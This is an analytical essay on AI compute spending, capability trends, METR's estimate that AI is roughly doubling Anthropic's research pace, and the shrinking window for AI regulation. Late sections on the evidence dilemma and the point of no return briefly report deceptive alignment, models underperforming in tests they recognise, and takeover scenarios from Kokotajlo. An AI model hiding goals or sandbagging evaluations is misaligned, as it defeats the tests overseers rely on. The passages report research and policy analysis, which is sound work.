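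OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The company expects $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*). OpenAI's revenue is not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

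Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the hardware. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

Investors fund computing power before AI companies earn the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders pay for the chips and buildings and are repaid from the rent Anthropic will pay to use them. Google and the chip supplier Broadcom promise to cover part of the loss if the payments stop. The senior lenders, whom Broadcom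 protects, accepted 5.75% interest on most of the money for chips, while the lenders without that protection wanted 8.5%. Borrowing lets compute grow faster than revenue, but if revenue falls short, lenders and suppliers also lose money.

### Competition between companies and countries

A company that spends cautiously can lose customers to a rival with more chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI used this difference as a selling point. Demand for Anthropic's models then grew so fast that it rented all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Competition also lowers prices.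 Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so the company had to sell more to pay for the same amount of compute.

Investors sometimes resist higher spending. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to the company's heavy spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day in October after disappointing results. Google still kept its spending plan for 2026 and expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

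Governments have similar reasons to keep going, though they compete for military and economic power rather than market share. The US has a large lead in hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But a lead in software can disappear within months, because a follower can copy better methods without repeating the failed experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so even people who worry about the pace of AI may want more construction in particular places. Private companies are paying for most of the American expansion, so rivalry with China probably matters less as a source of money than as a reason for the government not to restrain them.

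### From inputs to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The index has risen in a roughly straight line while the inputs have multiplied, which suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a similar number of points. If software improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. That is about 1.7 tenfold increases, each worth about 8 points. The calculation is crude because it attributes all progress to training and none to longer answers, but it shows why developers have to multiply their spending to keep improving at the same speed.

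In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch AI revised its method in early November, so later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On the revised index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A five-point gain usually takes about four months, but this one took about two.

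One jump does not establish a new trend. Todd examined a similar case earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's version of the index showed six months of progress in two months with its Mythos model, while outside estimates using Epoch AI's version placed Mythos on trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version includes more programming and long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He thought the jump was more likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run than the start of a lasting acceleration.

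A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between fields. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics in September but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Developers can train models to do well on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain, and benchmarks leave out much of what makes an employee useful. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of employees. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so extending the trend line gives a future score but not a date for AGI.

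### What could slow the growth

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has increased production, by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At these rates, two companies that together held a fifth of the total would hold about 80% within five years, and could hardly keep outgrowing the industry after that.

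Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip industry's bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a single unit.

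Capital is getting tighter too. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at five large technology companies was growing about 70% a year while their cash from operations was growing only 23%, so spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in that quarter. They are still profitable and can borrow, but they can no longer fund this growth from their current income. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay about level until 2030. Such forecasts can be too low. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised their plans by at least $80 billion.

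Electricity and construction limit how quickly companies can spend the money. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer needs a site with permits and a large grid connection, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, even though demand still exceeded its supply.

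Growth at the largest sites may already be slowing. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months. The largest known site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, so on this trend the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so the record will fall behind the trend unless a larger site opens.

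The supply of training data is harder to assess. Lifland allowed for a shortage when he moved his forecast later. But developers increasingly use models to write training examples and pay contractors to build practice tasks, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Shortages are probably least serious in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

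### Why the chance of AGI may be highest soon

If inputs can't keep multiplying much beyond 2030, AGI is more likely to arrive in any one year before the slowdown than in any one year after it. This follows if nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, as estimated today, is then proportional to the number of tenfold increases in that year.

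Training compute growing 5 times a year makes 0.7 of a step. If spending levelled off, the compute that developers could buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.49 times, or 0.17 of a step. The effect on the chance of AGI depends on what happens to software:

| Software progress after spending levels off | Steps a year now | Steps a year afterwards | Yearly chance compared with now |
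|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10× a year | 1.70 | 1.17 | 69% |
| Stays at 3× a year | 1.18 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Slows in proportion to compute, from 10× | 1.70 | 0.42 | 25% |
| Speeds up from 10× to 100× a year | 1.70 | 2.17 | 128% |

The argument is strong only if software progress depends heavily on larger training runs, as in the third row. If software progress continues without them, the yearly chance falls by less than half, and much of the probability remains in the 2030s and 2040s. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" around 2029. If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still increase for years, and companies could train new models with the compute they had.

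The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch AI thought trends in training compute and cost would probably continue through 2030, while the analysts' consensus is that spending will level off after 2027. The two views are partly compatible, because some of the money spent in 2027 will pay for buildings that open in 2029. The slowdown could also come later if AI's revenue keeps growing. In a calculation that You and Bye themselves call very naive, revenue that triples every year would match today's world economy in about six years, so either revenue growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

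In the last row of the table, AI systems take over enough of the research to double the pace of software progress, which more than makes up for the lost growth in compute. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of overall progress due mostly to AI, makes this more than a theoretical possibility. But both human and AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and Todd estimated earlier in 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. If AI can automate most research before spending levels off, the yearly chance of AGI may never fall. Otherwise, that chance is highest in the years until about 2030, just before a range of "5 to 25 years" counted from 2026 begins.

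## AI systems that speed up AI research

If growth in spending slows around 2030, AI can make up for it only by speeding up research a great deal. A better model does more of the work of building AI, such as writing code and running experiments, so researchers find improvements sooner. The next model then arrives earlier and can do even more of the work. AI-driven acceleration is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from this loop. AI companies already get some of it, but people disagree about how much and whether the effect grows or fades with each new model.

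### When progress accelerates, holds steady or fades

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Its growth rate, g, depends on research effort, E, and on how hard the next improvement is to find:

g = k × E / S^b

Here k is a constant, and b measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also increases the research effort. Suppose effort grows in proportion to S^a. The equation becomes

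g = k × S^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, each improvement adds more research effort than the growing difficulty cancels out, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. If a is smaller, software still improves, but at a falling percentage rate. The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| Returns to research | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
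|---|---|---|---|
| a is 0.3 above b | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | 2.3 years |
| a equals b | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| a is 0.3 below b | 14 months | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in returns determines whether that takes two years or fifteen. The equation leaves out growth in chips and staff, so real progress would fade more slowly than in the last row for as long as companies keep adding them.

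### Faster staff and faster progress

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up overall AI progress by much less than 1.7 times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those any bigger. Doubling the pace of overall progress therefore requires software to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

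Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold. If staff become 1.7 times as productive, software improves about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by only 18%. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.2 times as fast, which would require staff to be nearly five times as productive. If software efficiency grows only threefold a year, staff who are 1.7 times as productive speed up overall progress by 12%, and they would have to be more than seven times as productive to make it 1.7 times as fast.

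Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks that doubling overall progress may now take a tenfold gain in labour, because several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Such a gain would be like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside the company, rather than a team of ten, whose members would have to coordinate and wait for one another.

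In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own gain at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. They answered by reacting with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even in a more careful study, METR (2026) could not reliably measure how long a task took programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI systems speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews with staff. The team reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models,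 measurements from training, records of computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and the company's forecasts for a future model. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

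METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out that the pace has changed very little.

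The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic's newer internal models strengthen the case for a lasting speedup, because they don't fit the view that the company made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reach that view. Todd had considered something like it likely earlier in the year. However, Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

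Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said this material could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

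Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These are reasons for caution, but METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected much acceleration.

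### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

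So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw early signs that it might soon do so.

Lifland and colleagues derived their figure of 1.7 for AI-driven acceleration from METR's doubling of the pace and AI's 80% share of it. They reckon this is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The figure matches a calculation that multiplies AI's effect on the pace, 2 to the power of 0.8 (about 1.74), by 1.15 for all other factors. Taking 80% of the added speed instead would give 1.8.

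Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they can test K times as many ideas, so the company has good reason to give them K times as much R&D compute. The extra labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and the extra compute for 45%. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% to AI and 36% to R&D compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in R&D compute.

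The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that additional compute always costs the same. Anthropic had to rent expensive compute at short notice in 2026, so its costs probably rose. But AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. A share between 44% and 80% seems more likely than either figure.

Some of the disagreement may also be about which effects to credit to AI. Without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have had less use for extra compute, so METR may have counted the effects of that compute as effects of AI.

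The estimate of AI-driven acceleration depends on both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it:

| Overall speed-up | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Before METR's report, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. More cautious readings of METR's evidence fall in or near that range, so someone who gives a lot of weight to the other developers' models has less reason to be surprised. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely on the figure of 1.7.

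### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

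In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

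In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the February edition of Anthropic's risk report for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions and for counting one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the report.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that observed progress was fast enough to meet the threshold.

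Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate. METR also compared recent progress with the pace over the preceding year and a half, while the policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained pace. If part of that year and a half was unusually slow, Anthropic could have doubled its pace by METR's measure without doubling it by the policy's.

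### Compute for experiments

An experiment may have to wait for chips even if AI writes its code in an afternoon. One researcher told METR that the team was no longer short of code, only of ideas and compute. METR nevertheless expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli suggests that this is because Anthropic can buy more. If so, the forecast would not hold for a company that could not increase its R&D compute.

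Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop with three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. He now thinks the first effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second. He considers a doubling of the pace enough to refute some economists' view that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows equally fast, but he still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will slow progress later.

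In arguing against the economists, Davidson assumes that only labour growth has accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute along with its labour, the past year is little evidence of what happens when labour grows alone. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while R&D compute stays fixed raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, a in the growth equation is 0.55, and progress accelerates only if b is below that. If labour grows faster than software efficiency, as Davidson's first stage suggests it might, a is higher.

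Some improvements may also depend on ever larger training runs, which AI labour would not replace. The transformer's advantage depended on such runs in the experiment that Ho described.

AI could reduce the need for compute by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new, open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always wrote the code, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of compute on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two try each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

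The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the compute ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best human attempts, but perhaps only slightly. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

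In the growth equation, better judgement of this kind acts like extra compute, which weakens the case for a lasting shortage. But Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results and found no change in trend. By that measure, performance still doubled only about every 15 months. The models have become much quicker at matching a good human result but have improved more slowly at surpassing it. The researchers also gave every model its problem in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose what to work on.

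### Tasks with no clear answer

Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI warns that progress since 2024 may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's update of 20 November tested some of these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. The models' progress was still exponential on some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much worse at designing new tests for AI systems, which is METR's own job, and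 METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In November, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and got a similar result, with no model meeting the standard for employees. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious fault in a system meant to check research without supervision. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

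*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a worse one. Experienced researchers judged 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with their judgements 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and kept only the pairs they felt confident about, so these were not unusually difficult cases.

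Weak judgement limits the speed-up even if AI does everything else instantly. A commenter on a post by Kwa, who also works at METR, considered a researcher who spends half the working day on tasks other than coding. If those tasks can't go faster, instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. If people had to do a tenth of the work, output could rise at most tenfold. Another commenter said their company now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

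These results make full automation of AI research in the next few months unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against continued acceleration. Research can still speed up if humans choose the direction and leave the programming and much of the experimental design to AI, which is roughly how Anthropic has sped up so far. Judgement may also improve quickly. On *TasteVal*, models went from well behind the best human attempts to ahead of them within about a year. It is less clear how developers would train a model to choose good problems, since they would have to wait to see how the research turned out or rely on human opinion.

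### Falling returns

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and faster research uses them up sooner. Cotra points out that this makes a doubled pace hard to maintain as well as reach. If research effort had to double every year to keep progress steady at the old pace, it would have to quadruple every year at twice that pace, because new ideas would get harder to find twice as quickly. Anthropic can't hire people that fast, so unless it greatly increases its compute, most of the growth has to come from better AI.

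There is some sign that the gain from using AI is growing. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in April 2026 and a twelvefold gain in October. The two polls may have used slightly different questions, but a rise that large in six months would be enough to sustain the faster pace of research for a while.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Mowshowitz both report that METR found no strong evidence of falling returns and no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so public evidence is thinnest on the question that determines which row of the growth table applies. Benchmarks may not help much either, because Anthropic's models already score near the top on many of them, and a real slowdown would be hard to distinguish from a test that has become too easy.

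Davidson now thinks research effort produces slightly more progress than he had assumed. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve without a matching increase in effort, but a new method like this may bring only a one-off gain. He considers an accelerating loop more likely than he did before METR's report. He is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project, however, and thinks it "could go either way." Even if the loop does not accelerate, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts people could cope with that.

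## Why the time for action ends before the danger arrives

The time to respond to AI progress can run out before anything visibly goes wrong. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that planners should worry less about the day AI systems take control than about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. He quotes Ord's similar point about climate change, whose effects are so delayed that the chance to prevent them can pass long before they appear.

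Kokotajlo gives three examples of a point of no return that comes before AI takes over. In the first, a company has confined a superhuman AI system that nobody knows how to align, and rivals will soon build and release their own. AI might still need years to conquer the world, but it is too late to convince the rivals of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, although safety research has fallen behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that governments and AI companies will not take the risk seriously. The second and third examples don't involve superhuman AI, so the point of no return could come before AGI exists.

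The point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. A rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) comes too late once somebody has published them, because nobody can recall the copies. But a rule on how the police may use the same model could still work years later. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually, and may already have begun to. Mowshowitz expects a gradual loss but still finds the term "point of no return" useful. In November 2026 he considered it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity would pass it in 2027.

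### The latest start date

The last date on which work on a measure can begin is

latest start date = arrival date − gap − lead time.

The gap is the time between the point of no return and the arrival of the danger. If a dangerous system arrives in 2034 and the point of no return comes two years earlier, work on a licensing law that takes five years to put in place has to start by 2027 instead of 2029. The table applies the same five-year lead time to other arrival dates, including 2031 and 2051, the ends of the 5-to-25-year range counted from 2026.

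| Danger arrives | Latest start with no gap | With a two-year gap | With a four-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 2034 | 2029 | 2027 | 2025 |
| 2051 | 2046 | 2044 | 2042 |

With a two-year gap, if the danger is 5 to 25 years away, the last chance to start the law falls between two years ago and 18 years from now. A one-year error in the gap matters as much as a one-year error in the arrival date, though forecasters have put far more work into arrival dates. The gap can also be negative. If people could still shut down a dangerous system for six months after it appeared, they would have until six months after the arrival date to act.

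### What makes the gap wider

The public usually learns what a model can do when a company releases it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that began with a 2023 summit of governments, points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. A company could use a superhuman AI researcher to speed up its own research without releasing it. A law that requires tests before release might therefore apply only after the company has already used the system this way.

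Theft could also cut short the time to act. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Better security would narrow this part of the gap between the end of the time for action and the arrival of the danger.

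Political power can become hard to redistribute before anyone has misused it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of a deal in which the US and China each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty if they develop superintelligence first. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one country has developed superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. The weakness of this example is that the deal would be hard to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI may eventually make such promises binding, but countries may be most willing to agree before then, when enforcement is weakest.

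Precedents can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments will likely make the next major agreements on space by about 2027, before any large industry exists there. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year, the people now running governments and AI companies will probably make most of the decisions.

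### The evidence dilemma

Governments often wait for evidence of harm before they regulate. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for AI: measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The safety report's 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench rules that don't work.

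Rules written early can become outdated. Some governments, for example, decide which models need extra precautions by how much compute developers used to train them. Reasoning models then improved by using more compute while answering, which these rules don't count. The rules may therefore miss models as capable as the ones they were written to cover.

Waiting also has problems, because the evidence may come late or be misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models can also tell some tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. AI companies know the most about their own systems, but they don't have to publish much of what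 they know.

The dilemma is most severe for loss of control. A system might behave well during tests because it is hiding goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The 2025 report concludes that if this deception is common and AI progress is extremely rapid, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the technical and political work. It does not claim that either condition holds, and it describes the probability of losing control as particularly contested.

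Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. But it defers risks that depend on capabilities not yet on the horizon, because safeguards are easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise. The company expects to foresee these risks in time if safety research speeds up alongside AI. This seems sensible while progress is steady. If AI research accelerates, a capability might appear on the horizon and come into use before researchers can build the safeguard.

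Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to setting the standard of evidence too high, because people used the language of evidence-based policy to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They want the first AI regulations to help people find and study the risks, and list 15 goals for such rules. They find substantial room for improvement in all the places they examined, including the US, China and the EU. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends mechanisms that regularly produce evidence.

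Rules such as reporting requirements are a good place to start, because a government that has overestimated the danger loses less from them than from a ban. But they still need lead time. If the point of no return is in 2032 and a law takes five years, legislators need the evidence by 2027. To act on later evidence, they would have to do most of the work beforehand, for example by passing a law whose strictest provisions apply only if a model fails a specified test. Some AI companies have made voluntary "if-then" commitments of this kind. It is difficult, however, to choose a test that will still detect the danger when it comes.

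### A century of progress in a decade

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, when technology could change much faster than people can make decisions about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the progress of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

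If technology advanced ten times as fast, people's thinking and negotiating would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of technological progress at its normal pace with everybody awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

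The effect on a law that takes five years is easy to calculate:

| Speed of progress | Change during the five years | Time in which legislators would have to finish to see only five years' worth of change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 years' worth | 5 years |
| 2 times | 10 years' worth | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 25 years' worth | 1 year |
| 10 times | 50 years' worth | 6 months |

If technology advanced at ten times the normal speed, legislators who began work on a law in 1925 would see it take effect five years later, in a world with the technology of 1975. Those fifty years of progress include the discovery of penicillin and the moon landings. METR's November estimate for Anthropic corresponds to the second row only for the company's progress on well-specified AI tasks, and only if the faster pace lasts.

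MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some work, so progress rises only with effort to the power of 0.75. Making progress ten times as fast therefore takes about 21.5 times as much effort from the start. New ideas also get harder to find, so effort then has to grow by 40% a year to keep that pace, or about 29-fold over ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620.

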